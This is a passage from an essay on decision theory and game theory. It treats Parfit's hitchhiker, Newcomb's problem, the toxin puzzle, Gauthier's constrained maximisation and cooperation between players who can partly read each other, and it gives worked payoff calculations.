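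These figures apply only if the driver acts on her reading of the traveller. Suppose the trip costs her $600 in time and fuel, and her readings are 90 percent accurate. If half of all travellers would pay, nine in ten of those who look like payers would do so, and she can expect an average of $900 from them. If only one traveller in ten would pay, only half of those who look like payers would do so. She can then expect an average of $500, which is less than the trip costs her, so she stops for nobody. Being readable does little for an honest traveller if most others on that road are dishonest and the driver sometimes makes mistakes.

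### Newcomb's problem with the box already open

Greene's main claim about the hitchhiker is that he faces a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the standard version, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she forecast that you would take only that box, or left it empty if she forecast that you would take both.

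Two theories of rational choice disagree about this case. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that one has performed them. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the case with the same 90 percent accuracy. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there and has an expected value of $900,000, while taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about. Since the million is already either in the box or not, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the million is there.

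In the open version, the second box is transparent too. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in it only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. Once you see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so the theories now agree that you should take both boxes, which gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

The rescued traveller is in the same position, because being home shows him what the driver predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call the two problems precisely equivalent, and the payoffs match. If the traveller starts with $1,000 in his wallet, he ends up with $1,000,000 if he gets home and pays, the same as for leaving the $1,000 in the open problem; $1,001,000 if he gets home and doesn't pay, the same as for taking both boxes; and $1,000 if the driver leaves him, the same as for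 finding the second box empty and taking the $1,000.

The closed problem has a slightly higher break-even accuracy of (B + c)/2B, or 50.05 percent. Someone who takes only the closed box gives up the $1,000 even if it is empty, whereas the traveller pays only if the driver rescues him. All these thresholds are for someone who values every dollar equally. For someone with no other money whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his wealth, the closed threshold is about two-thirds.

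People often feel that the traveller should pay but that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains this. The traveller's story emphasises death in the desert, while the box story emphasises the money, and refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. Treating the cases differently requires a reason other than the payoffs, such as that breaking a promise is wrong.

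Greene thinks open Newcomb problems are common, although closed ones may be very rare. Decisions about tenure, marriage, parole and security clearance depend on forecasts of what someone will do afterwards, and these forecasts are probably a little more accurate than chance. Most real cases are less pure than Parfit's, because the person also has ordinary reasons to follow through. A professor who stops working after getting tenure, for example, loses the respect of her colleagues.

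### Whether to pay once home

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a stranded traveller would benefit from becoming someone who will pay, but they disagree about whether paying is rational when payment is due.

Causal decision theorists say that it is not rational for the traveller to pay once the rescue is over, because paying can only make him poorer. The usual objection is that people who reason this way get left in the desert. The philosopher David Lewis replied, about the closed version of Newcomb's problem, that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Greene objects that the predictor responds to what people will do, however they reason. The driver rescues a traveller who would pay because he would feel dreadful otherwise, even though he is rational by causal decision theory's own standards, and she leaves behind one who would keep the money only because he is muddled.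 Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with a predictor who rewards people for choosing the alphabetically first option by following a rule that says to do so. That predictor would be unfair to every other way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice.

This rebuts Lewis's slogan without refuting CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept that rational people sometimes do worse but say it isn't their fault, because those who took both boxes and got $1,000 never had the opportunity to get more. Arif Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual verdict on Frankfurt cases cannot use this "opportunity defence". In these cases, someone stands ready to stop a person from choosing otherwise but never has to step in. The usual verdict is that the person had no opportunity to do anything else.

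EDT recommends taking one box when the box is closed, but it does not help the traveller. Once he is home, he already knows that the driver rescued him, so paying would give him no further evidence of the rescue. Greene thinks it counts against EDT that its recommendation changes when the outcome is known. Before the box is opened, you know that it is either full or empty, and that EDT would recommend taking both boxes in either case once you saw inside. It seems strange that not looking makes it rational to take only one. Someone following EDT would pay to avoid looking. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, she expects $900,000 if the box stays closed and $101,000 if she sees inside, so a blindfold is worth up to $799,000 to her.

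Some defenders of EDT remove the inconsistency by taking both boxes in the closed problem too. They argue that whatever lets the predictor forecast your choice must work through your beliefs and desires. Once you know these through reflection, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. This is known as the metatickle defence. Brian Skyrms showed that on one plausible model of deliberation this doesn't always happen. Huttegger offers other models on which it does, and concludes that the two theories conflict only when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent. The defence would make EDT more coherent, but it would still leave the traveller stranded in the desert.

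Another reply is that the traveller's real problem is his inability to bind himself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational people are punished for this inability in situations like his. If the traveller could make an enforceable bet like the house buyer's, forfeiting $5,000 unless he paid the driver, making it would be rational under CDT. With Greene's figures, binding himself would raise his expected gain from $100,000 to $899,100, so he should be willing to spend up to $799,100 on it. Greene answers that this is a different decision problem, because a problem is defined partly by the available options. A traveller who could charm the driver into rescuing him would also get home, but nobody would say that Parfit's traveller is being punished for a lack of charm. The bet he could have made in other circumstances doesn't determine what he should do when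 he can't make it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. Some causal decision theorists reject this step and accept that what is rational can change over time. Binding himself in the desert would cause the traveller to be rescued, but paying once he is home causes nothing he wants.

Parfit takes a similar view in a later essay, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He describes a robber who will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but if the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, that act is not rational merely because it comes from a useful state of mind. Likewise, being trustworthy may help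 the traveller when he asks for a ride and burden him when he has to pay. Parfit adds that even if believing some theory of rationality would make our lives go better, that would not be evidence for the theory's truth.

The case for paying therefore needs a reason to judge an act by something other than its own effects. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the choice of what to judge to the design of a drug trial. If the trial tests acts, we compare travellers who are already home, and those who don't pay are $1,000 richer than those who do. If it tests ways of making decisions, we have to start with travellers still in the desert, and the payers do far better. Most contributors to the collection that contains Greene's essay judge choices rather than dispositions to choose, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review, *Newcomb's Problem*. The trial can't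 settle which comparison is right, since each correctly answers a different question.

### Theories on which he pays

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, published in 1990, is closest to the ordinary view of promises. In the desert, the traveller sees that a plan to pay would be best for him and resolves to follow it, and at home he pays because he resolved to. The theory works in the hitchhiker's case because the driver makes her offer before she predicts, which gives him a chance to resolve to pay. If she decides while he is asleep, he has no such chance, and resolute choice lets him keep the money, as a straightforward maximiser would. A critic can also ask why a resolution should bind him once keeping it no longer benefits him.

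A theory can cover cases without warning by using the plan the person would have made. Christopher Meacham's 2010 version uses the plan he would choose with his initial beliefs, before he had any evidence. Greene objects that someone without evidence would not know the date, so he would have to guess whether the prediction was still to come. Paying is the best plan only if the prediction might still be to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, the theory recommends paying the $1,000 only if he thinks the chance of that is more than about one in a thousand. For a payment above $500,000, a 50% chance would not be enough.

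Greene's own proposal in 2013 was inceptive maximisation. An agent should act according to the plan that would have maximised his expected utility if he had followed it from the beginning. He need not have made any plan, and he can use what he has learned since. If the traveller finds out at home that the driver decided by tossing a coin, he can keep his money, because a plan to pay a driver like that would never have been worth following.

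Greene has the plan made at the very beginning because of a case with two predictors. Suppose that before the usual predictor makes her forecast, a more generous one puts aside $1 billion for you if she forecasts that you will take the extra $1,000. Both are 90 percent accurate. People who take the $1,000 get about $900 million on average, and people who refuse it get about $101 million. A plan made between the two forecasts would still favour refusing, because only a plan made before both forecasts takes both into account.

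But "the beginning" needs a definition. If it is the agent's birth, the cutoff is arbitrary, because a prediction made a minute after birth counts and one made a minute before doesn't. Greene leaned towards the beginning of everything. That avoids the arbitrary cutoff, but the traveller must then justify spending $1,000 by a plan that nobody could have made. By 2018 he had changed his view, writing that a test of a decision theory should start when the agent can adopt it, and that a prediction made before someone was born tests whatever produced that person. He also found none of the earlier theories of this type entirely satisfactory.

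Any such theory also has to handle an imaginary case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Abstaining would be evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it wouldn't remove the lesion if you did, so if you enjoy smoking you may as well smoke. Inceptive maximisation gives this answer because a plan to abstain, even one made before the lesion formed, would not have prevented it, whereas a plan to pay would have affected the driver's prediction.

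Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach the same pair of answers without referring to an earlier time. In their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats his decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would have the best results, wherever that output makes a difference. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor runs something like the agent's procedure in her head. When the traveller imagines refusing, he must therefore also imagine that the driver predicted a refusal and probably left him in the desert. The lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's decision, so someone deciding whether to smoke can imagine smoking without imagining any change in his health.

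An FDT agent therefore pays the driver, and it also leaves the $1,000 behind when it can see that both boxes are full. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, so FDT agents nearly always get home. They don't need a warning or a way to bind themselves, and they never have to avoid information.

FDT requires a strange way of imagining alternatives. If the traveller's procedure leads him to pay, it does so as a matter of logic, yet he has to consider what would happen if it led him to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. The traveller also knows that he is already home, and if the driver is sometimes wrong, he could refuse and be one of the lucky non-payers. To pay anyway, he has to care about how his procedure does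 across all the cases in which it might operate, including those he knows he is not in.

It is also unclear how far FDT covers ordinary drivers. A driver who reconstructs the hitchhiker's reasoning is doing something like what the second calculator does. A driver who has noticed that men with his accent tend to pay is relying on a correlation, like the one between smoking and the lesion, although her predictions may be accurate enough to leave payers better off. Reading a blush probably falls somewhere in between. If he blushes because he has worked out that he will refuse, she is responding to an effect of his own calculation.

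### Intending to do what you will have no reason to do

All these theories concern what the traveller should do at home. In the desert, he may also be unable to sincerely intend to pay if he expects to have no reason to pay later. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this problem. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would be paid hours before it is time to drink, and you could keep the money even if you then changed your mind.

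A day's illness is worth enduring for $1,000,000, so you have an excellent reason to form the intention to drink. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this tonight, you seem unable to intend to drink. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to.

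Greene thinks the puzzle poses no special problem for straightforward maximisers. Before midnight they should choose to intend to drink, and after midnight they should drop the intention, so they are as likely as anyone to get the money. They would lose out only if the billionaire instead paid people he predicted would drink. But a maximiser who knows that he will drop the intention after midnight may be unable to form it. If so, he loses the million even though the billionaire reads only his intention, and a driver who could read only intentions would leave him in the desert too. Greene is right that the driver cares about the payment and not the intention. But for someone who understands himself, a sincere intention to pay depends on predicting that he will pay, so the intention and the payment are harder to separate than Greene's argument suggests.

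A person's intention can differ from what they will do if they know themselves imperfectly or if someone else controls the act. McClennen pointed out that if you hired someone to force the toxin down your throat, you would drink it but might still not intend to. In that case the billionaire, who pays for the intention, would owe you nothing. The driver only needs to be paid, so she would be happy with a traveller whose bank was going to pay her whether or not he intended to.

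A resolute chooser can win the million. If resolving tonight to drink gives him a reason to drink tomorrow, he can expect to drink, so he can intend to. He then has to drink, and is ill for a day, even though the money is already in his account. Gauthier also tried to connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it, and Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticised both attempts. The traveller's prospects in the desert depend partly on this dispute. If he accepts Parfit's view that paying would be irrational, he may need something like the drug that the robber's victim takes to make himself a payer, but if he thinks that paying would be rational, he can simply decide to pay.

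Kavka's billionaire reads minds perfectly. Wapner (2024) replaces him with a fallible lie detector, and puts current estimates of such devices' accuracy at 70 to 80 percent for both true and false statements. At 75 percent accuracy, someone who sincerely says he intends to drink the toxin has a 75 percent chance of winning the million, while a liar has a 25 percent chance. The ability to form the intention is then worth $500,000 on average, half its value with a perfect mind reader.

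### Whether the prediction is really over

The argument for keeping the money depends on the traveller's choice coming too late to affect the driver's decision. Some philosophers question whether the agent in Newcomb's problem can be sure that the choice comes too late to affect the prediction.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that realistic closed Newcomb problems are possible. A predictor could examine people, look at their histories and use statistical patterns to forecast their choices well enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes in such cases. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, as functionalists about consciousness hold, the person deciding can't tell whether they are real or simulated. A simulated person's choice causes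 the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even CDT recommends taking only one box.

The same reasoning would apply to a traveller who is already at home. Suppose he might be the driver's simulation, and he cares about what happens to the real man in the desert. Paying costs $1,000 if he is real and secures a rescue worth $1,000,000 if he is simulated, so he should pay if he thinks the chance that he is simulated is above about one in a thousand. But a driver who has only noticed a blush is not running a simulation, so her passenger does not have this reason to pay.

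Newcomb's problem also becomes an ordinary game if the predictor can sometimes move last. The visible reward is r and the hidden one is R. She fills the closed box or leaves it empty, and then you choose. You believe that with probability p she will see your choice and be able to reset the box, putting R in it if you took one box and nothing if you took both. Otherwise, the box stays as it was. If she moves last, taking one box gets you R and taking both gets you r. If she doesn't, taking both gets you r more than taking one. Taking one box is therefore worth pR − r more on average, and you should do it if p is at least r/R. With the usual amounts, that is one chance in a thousand.

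The predictor's accuracy then follows from the game, so we need not assume it. Suppose she knows p and wants her prediction to be right. If p is at least r/R, she knows you will take only the closed box, so she fills it at the start and you get the million. If p is lower, she leaves it empty and you take both boxes for $1,000. She is right in both cases, although she has no special insight into your mind. The result also holds if you are averse to risk. But if you like risk enough, then for some range of beliefs you would take both boxes if she had filled the closed one and only the closed one if she had left it empty, so her prediction would be wrong whichever she chose.

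This explains how someone could have a perfect record without mysterious powers, but it does so by giving your choice a chance of affecting what is in the box. A causal decision theorist can agree with every step. The explanation doesn't help Parfit's driver, who has already brought the traveller home and can't take him back to the desert. For the traveller, p is zero. The driver could raise p by keeping his suitcase in her boot until he pays. If he values the suitcase at more than $1,000, he will pay to get it back, and she no longer needs to predict anything.

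## Mutual promises when each side can partly read the other

In the desert, only the traveller's promise was in doubt, because he could see whether the driver had stopped. Often both parties make promises, and both have to act before they can check whether the other has kept theirs. Suppose Ann and Bob each promise to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 3 each if both keep their word and 1 each if both break it. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both are opaque, neither promise is credible. But if Bob can partly read Ann, what he does may depend on whether she is someone who keeps her word, and what Ann does may depend on him in the same way if she can partly read him.

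### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued with a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by it. Gauthier took up the argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, provided she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. She defects against anyone she expects to defect. A straightforward maximiser breaks any agreement when she expects to gain by breaking it.

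The Foole takes Bob's behaviour as given, so Ann gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the chance that Bob cooperates. Gauthier replied that this chance depends on Ann's disposition if Bob can see it. When both are transparent, two constrained maximisers get 3 each. Any pair that includes a straightforward maximiser gets 1 each, so constraint is the better disposition.

People are at best translucent, so Gauthier also worked out how well they must read each other. He set the payoffs at 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. In all other meetings, both sides defect and get 1/3.

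Suppose everyone receives 1/3 without cooperation or exploitation. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, in which case they cooperate with probability p and each gain 1/3. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, in which case he exploits her with probability q and she loses 1/3. Her expected payoff is 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, so his expected payoff is 1/3 + 2rq/3. The constrained maximiser expects more when rp > (1 + r)q, or equivalently when p/q > 1 + 1/r.

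| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q needed with Gauthier's payoffs | p/q needed with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| nearly all | 2 | 1.5 |
| one half | 3 | 2 |
| one quarter | 5 | 3 |
| one tenth | 11 | 6 |

Constrained maximisers don't have to recognise each other often, but they do have to avoid being exploited. If two of them recognise each other only 30 percent of the time, but a straightforward maximiser exploits them only 5 percent of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 6, which is enough for constraint to do better in a population that is one quarter constrained. The chance of cooperation must be good enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. With this condition, *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects an earlier essay in which Gauthier argued that constraint does better simply because it offers some chance of cooperation and straightforward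 maximisation offers none.

The condition also has a tipping point. With a ratio of 3, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers if they make up more than half the population and worse if they make up less. If people copy whoever is doing well, a constrained majority grows and a constrained minority disappears. A few constrained maximisers among many straightforward ones can't spread by meeting people at random unless they are almost never fooled.

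Gauthier's formula gives everyone the same chance of being read, but a skilled liar is harder to read. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, p is 0.8 and q is 0.1. Constrained maximisers expect a payoff of 0.45, and ordinary straightforward maximisers expect about 0.37. Someone who can fool constrained maximisers half the time expects 0.50 by remaining a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier's argument gives him no reason to change unless he deals with better judges of character.

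### Choosing a disposition when the other side is choosing too

The formula leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximiser recognises the other but isn't recognised in return, so she cooperates and he defects, exploiting her by accident. Suppose each recognises the other 70 percent of the time, independently, and mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one 20 percent of the time. Both recognise each other in 49 percent of meetings, which makes Gauthier's ratio 49/20, or 2.45. That is too low for constraint to be the better strategy in a population that is half constrained. In another 42 percent of meetings, only one recognises the other, and the two get 0 and 1. Their average of 1/2 is better than the 1/3 each would get if both defected. Counting these meetings raises the relevant ratio to 70/20, or 3.5, which is high enough to make constraint the better strategy. Counting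 them would not favour constraint in a game where being exploited was so bad that the average fell below the payoff for mutual defection.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) amended Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation but still rejected its conclusion. In his view, the argument applies only to a single person entering a population that follows fixed rules. He found that when two rational people meet and each choose whether to constrain themselves, both will do so only under very demanding assumptions.

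Part of the difficulty shows up if Ann and Bob each pick a disposition, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.1 as before. These are their expected payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob is constrained | Bob is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is constrained | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Ann is straightforward | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Because Ann and Bob can partly read each other, their game has the structure of a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both are constrained and another in which neither is. Cooperation is now possible, but it depends on trust, since Ann should choose constraint only if she thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that Bob will. Telling him "I am a constrained maximiser" is not self-signalling, because she wants him to be constrained whether or not she is.

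Ann also needs to know how well Bob reads people. If he is likely to miss her good character, he will probably defect, and then she should too. He has the same worry about her. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* goes far beyond Gauthier's requirements in concluding that each party's skill at detection must be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

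Many of Gauthier's interpreters have read the argument as assuming that people deal with each other repeatedly, and some of its appeal may come from that assumption. A straightforward maximiser can also keep his word in that setting, as long as breaking it would make others less willing to cooperate with him later. The two dispositions differ in the last dealing, where only the constrained maximiser still cooperates.

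### Where the disposition comes from

According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can get in dealings with similar people, and that once one has it, it is rational to act on it. The second claim faces the same objection as paying the driver after the rescue. Once Bob has read Ann and decided, she gets 1 more by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the problem in terms of intentions: if Ann benefits by ignoring an intention that Bob has observed, he has no reason to expect her to carry it out. Bob must therefore be able to read something that Ann can't drop between his reading and her choice.

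In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) objects that Gauthier does not explain how anyone comes to internalise such a disposition. The game theorist Ken Binmore made a related complaint in 1994, that Gauthier assumes that constrained maximisers exist when he should show how they arise from choices people could make in a properly specified game.

A proper specification is hard to give. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, asks why other dispositions are left out. Ann could, for example, cooperate with everyone, or only with straightforward maximisers. Once these are allowed, the original two dispositions are incomplete, because they don't specify what to do on meeting the new ones. The list can never be completed. Suppose there were a full list of strategies, each stating what to do against every strategy on it. We could then define a new strategy that responds to each listed strategy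 by doing the opposite of what that strategy does against itself. The new strategy would differ from every listed one in at least one response, so it could not have been on the list. Therefore, there can be no game in which players see each other's strategies completely and may respond in any way.

Conditional policies can also fail to determine what each side does. If Ann's policy is to do whatever Bob does and his is to do the opposite of whatever she does, no pair of choices fits both policies. If each copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit equally well. Nigel Howard avoided both problems in the 1960s and 1970s by putting policies on separate levels. Bob chooses a policy for responding to Ann's act, and Ann chooses a policy for responding to his policy. In one equilibrium, Bob copies Ann's act, and Ann cooperates if that is his policy and defects otherwise. But the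 theory does not determine which of them takes which level.

Wärneryd's solution is to let each player see only which of two groups the other belongs to. Group one contains everyone who cooperates with members of group one, and group two contains everyone else. Ann then has just four strategies, and the game is well defined. One equilibrium is for both players to cooperate with group one and defect against group two. Either player would cut their own payoff from 3 to 1 by joining group two. Ann only needs to know how Bob treats members of group one, not whether he is an exact copy of her.

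This equilibrium is vulnerable, however, because people who cooperate with everyone also belong to group one and do just as well there, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. If they made up more than two-thirds of the population, a defector would average more than 3, and defecting would again be the better strategy. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a tougher type of player, the reciprocal cooperator, who exploits unconditional cooperators and cooperates with those who would otherwise retaliate. She gets 4 from an unconditional cooperator, while a constrained maximiser gets 3, so Gauthier's disposition is not clearly the best even among people who can read each other well.

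### Emotions as the signal

The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that people can be trustworthy without deciding to be. Feelings such as guilt, love and anger can make people act against their immediate interest. These feelings are also visible and hard to fake, so others can judge from someone's face and manner how she is likely to behave.

Suppose Ann would feel guilty about cheating someone who had cooperated with her, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 2.5 to her, and cooperating with one is worth 3. She still prefers to defect against a defector. If Bob has the same preferences, they are again in a stag hunt, and each should cooperate if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. A blush or a tone of voice can give them that much confidence. Guilt also answers the objection about acting on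 the disposition, because Ann will want to keep her word when the time comes.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, accept a version of Frank's idea but not his theory. They read him as relying on constrained maximisation, and agree with Binmore that games allowing it have no consistent mathematics. In their view, emotions are social signals, shaped by culture, that help people settle which game they are playing, rather than inner states that leak out. Emotions can then serve as commitments in an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems right for the guilt example. Once Ann's payoffs include guilt, defecting is no longer her dominant strategy, and she needs assurance that Bob will cooperate.

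A cheat who could imitate the signs of guilt would profit from every cooperator he met. Wärneryd uses a standard example from biology, in which every conditional cooperator has a green beard. Defectors who grew green beards would get 4 from each cooperator instead of the 1 that other defectors get, so they would spread until the beard no longer identified cooperators. He therefore doubts that evolution would favour any trait that reliably reveals how its owner makes decisions. Frank argues in defence that some expressions are beyond conscious control, which makes them costly signals of the kind Spence described. A successful mimic gains 3 per meeting, so the signs work only if faking them lowers his payoff by more than that.

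Frank expected some cheats to survive despite the signs, because checking people takes effort and cooperators check less when cheats are rare. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.3 of her payoff to tell who is trustworthy and keep looking until she finds such a partner, which leaves her with 2.7. If she takes the first partner she meets, she gets on average 3 times the share of cooperators in the population. She therefore checks only if that share is below 90 percent. Below that level, cheats can pair only with each other and get 1, so they become rarer. Above it, nobody checks, and cheats do better than cooperators and become more common. The population settles at about nine cooperators to one cheat.

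### Talk that gives away the strategy

Bachi and colleagues supply the proper game that Binmore wanted. In their model, Ann and Bob talk after picking their strategies, and the reading probability p (not Gauthier's p) is the chance that the talk reveals one player's strategy to the other. Besides "always cooperate" and "always defect", they can choose "nice", which means cooperating on learning that the other player is also nice. In the simplest version, a nice player defects in every other case.

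When p is 1, two nice players get 3 each. A nice player never does worse than someone who always defects, whatever the other player chooses, and does better against another nice player. This differs from cheap talk because Ann does not control what Bob learns. She can say that she is nice while planning to defect, but if he reads her at all, he learns her plan. Cheap talk adds no equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this kind of talk adds one with full cooperation.

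If p is lower, nice players often learn nothing about each other and need a rule for that case. Suppose Bob is nice and cooperates unless he learns that Ann isn't. If she is nice too, she gets 3. If she always defects, she gets 1 when he reads her and 4 when he doesn't, for an average of 4 − 3p. She has no reason to cheat if p is at least 1/3, so full cooperation is then an equilibrium. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating a cooperator divided by the loss from getting caught. With Gauthier's payoffs, it is 1/2.

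When p is below 1/3, nice players who learn nothing can still cooperate with some probability x. By the same calculation, a player gains nothing by always defecting as long as x is no more than 2p/(1 − p). At that limit, each nice player cooperates with probability 3p overall. If the two readings are independent, both cooperate with probability (3p)², which is 9 percent when p is 0.1, 36 percent when it is 0.2 and 81 percent when it is 0.3. Bachi and colleagues prove that no symmetric equilibrium does better.

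Cooperation doesn't always increase so gradually with p. With payoffs of 14, 13, 10 and 0, their formulas allow full cooperation if p is at least one quarter and none if it is lower. Cheating gains little in this game, but a lone cooperator loses 10, so partial cooperation isn't worth the risk.

Since the players in this model never misread each other, a cheat can't exploit anyone who uses the simplest nice strategy. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, that strategy is an equilibrium at any p above zero. With payoffs of 14, 13, 10 and 0, it is an equilibrium only if p is at least two-thirds, because a nice player who recognises another without being recognised in return gets 0 instead of 10. Misreadings would make a large difference. With the first set of payoffs, if each nice player wrongly took the other for a cheat one time in ten, they would get 2.8 each, and p would have to be at least 40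 percent for full trust in the absence of bad news to be an equilibrium.

The model further assumes that nice players cooperate only with players whose strategy is exactly the same. If Ann cooperates half the time when she learns nothing and Bob only a third of the time, each defects on recognising the other, although both mean well. It also assumes that players can't change their strategies after talking. If Ann could, she would defect on learning that Bob was nice and was going to cooperate. The model therefore gives Binmore a well-defined game but doesn't explain what stops people from changing their strategies. Bachi and colleagues point out that talk plays the same formal role as contracts and commitment devices in other models, including those in which computer programs read each other.

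### Trust does not settle the terms

Bachi and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A player's minmax payoff is the most she can secure when the other player tries to minimise her payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. The theorem states that when p is 1, any pair of payoffs the players can produce by their choice of acts, random if necessary, is an equilibrium outcome as long as each player gets at least the minmax payoff. Each player's strategy is to carry out her part of the arrangement if she detects the matching strategy in the other player, and to punish him if she detects any other. If both players get strictly more than their minmax payoffs, some p below 1 is enough.

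Equilibrium outcomes can be lopsided. Suppose Bob always cooperates and Ann cooperates only half the time. She gets 3.5 on average and he gets 1.5, which is still more than the 1 he would get if she always defected. Ann will keep to this arrangement if Bob can read her at least one time in six. Bob has less to lose if he is caught defecting and would get 2.5 if he went unnoticed, so Ann must be able to read him at least two times in three. The even arrangement requires each to read the other only one time in three. When the readings are independent, raising p, the probability that each side reads the other, preserves all existing equilibrium payoffs, including the fair ones, and adds unfair ones.

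In the demand game, the minmax payoff is 0, because either party can hold the other to 0 by naming 10. Full transparency therefore supports a 5–5 split, a 9–1 split and even a wasteful agreement to take 2 each. Gauthier avoided this by building fairness into the disposition. His constrained maximiser accepts only agreements close to the one that minimises the largest concession, measured as the share of possible gain a party gives up. In the demand game, where each could hope for 10, that agreement is 5 each. But a bargainer who insisted on 9 could be just as readable and reliable, so readability alone doesn't show why Gauthier's standard should prevail.

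### Fear that a change of plan will show

Ann may cooperate even if nobody is reading her, as long as she thinks someone might be. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, give the example of two large firms deciding whether to sue each other. Each must discuss the decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose suing gains a firm $1 million and being sued costs it $20 million. If a firm expects its rival to sue when it hears of a coming lawsuit and to hold back otherwise, then suing is a bad idea when the probability of a leak is above 5 percent. Firms and governments may be easier to read in this way than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in front of many people.

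Ordinary game theory assumes that if Ann changed her strategy, Bob's would stay the same. Halpern and Pass let her believe that he might change his too. She doesn't need a policy for responding to his changes, and her belief doesn't have to be true. A causal decision theorist can also accept this reasoning, because if news of Ann's change leaks to Bob before he acts, it can cause him to act differently. The argument doesn't apply if Bob has already made an irrevocable choice.

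Halpern and Pass worked out what rational players could do if they were free to hold any beliefs of this kind. They assumed that each player expects the others to stay rational whatever that player does, expects the others to expect the same, and so on. Such players rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst, and then repeat the test on the strategies that remain. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes because it could bring 3, while defection guarantees only 1. In the demand game, every number from 0 to 10 passes, since any positive demand could leave the player with nothing. Translucency therefore makes cooperation reasonable, but it rules out very little unless the players' beliefs are more definite.

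In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) specified the players' beliefs and used them to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Suppose Ann intends to cooperate. She thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability β, but that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability α and defect too. If cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, Ann expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting, so she should cooperate if αβb is at least c. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, b is 3 and c is 1. If she is certain that Bob intends to cooperate, α must be at least 1/3, the same threshold as in Bachi and colleagues' model. If she thinks the probability is only 2/3, α must be at least 1/2.

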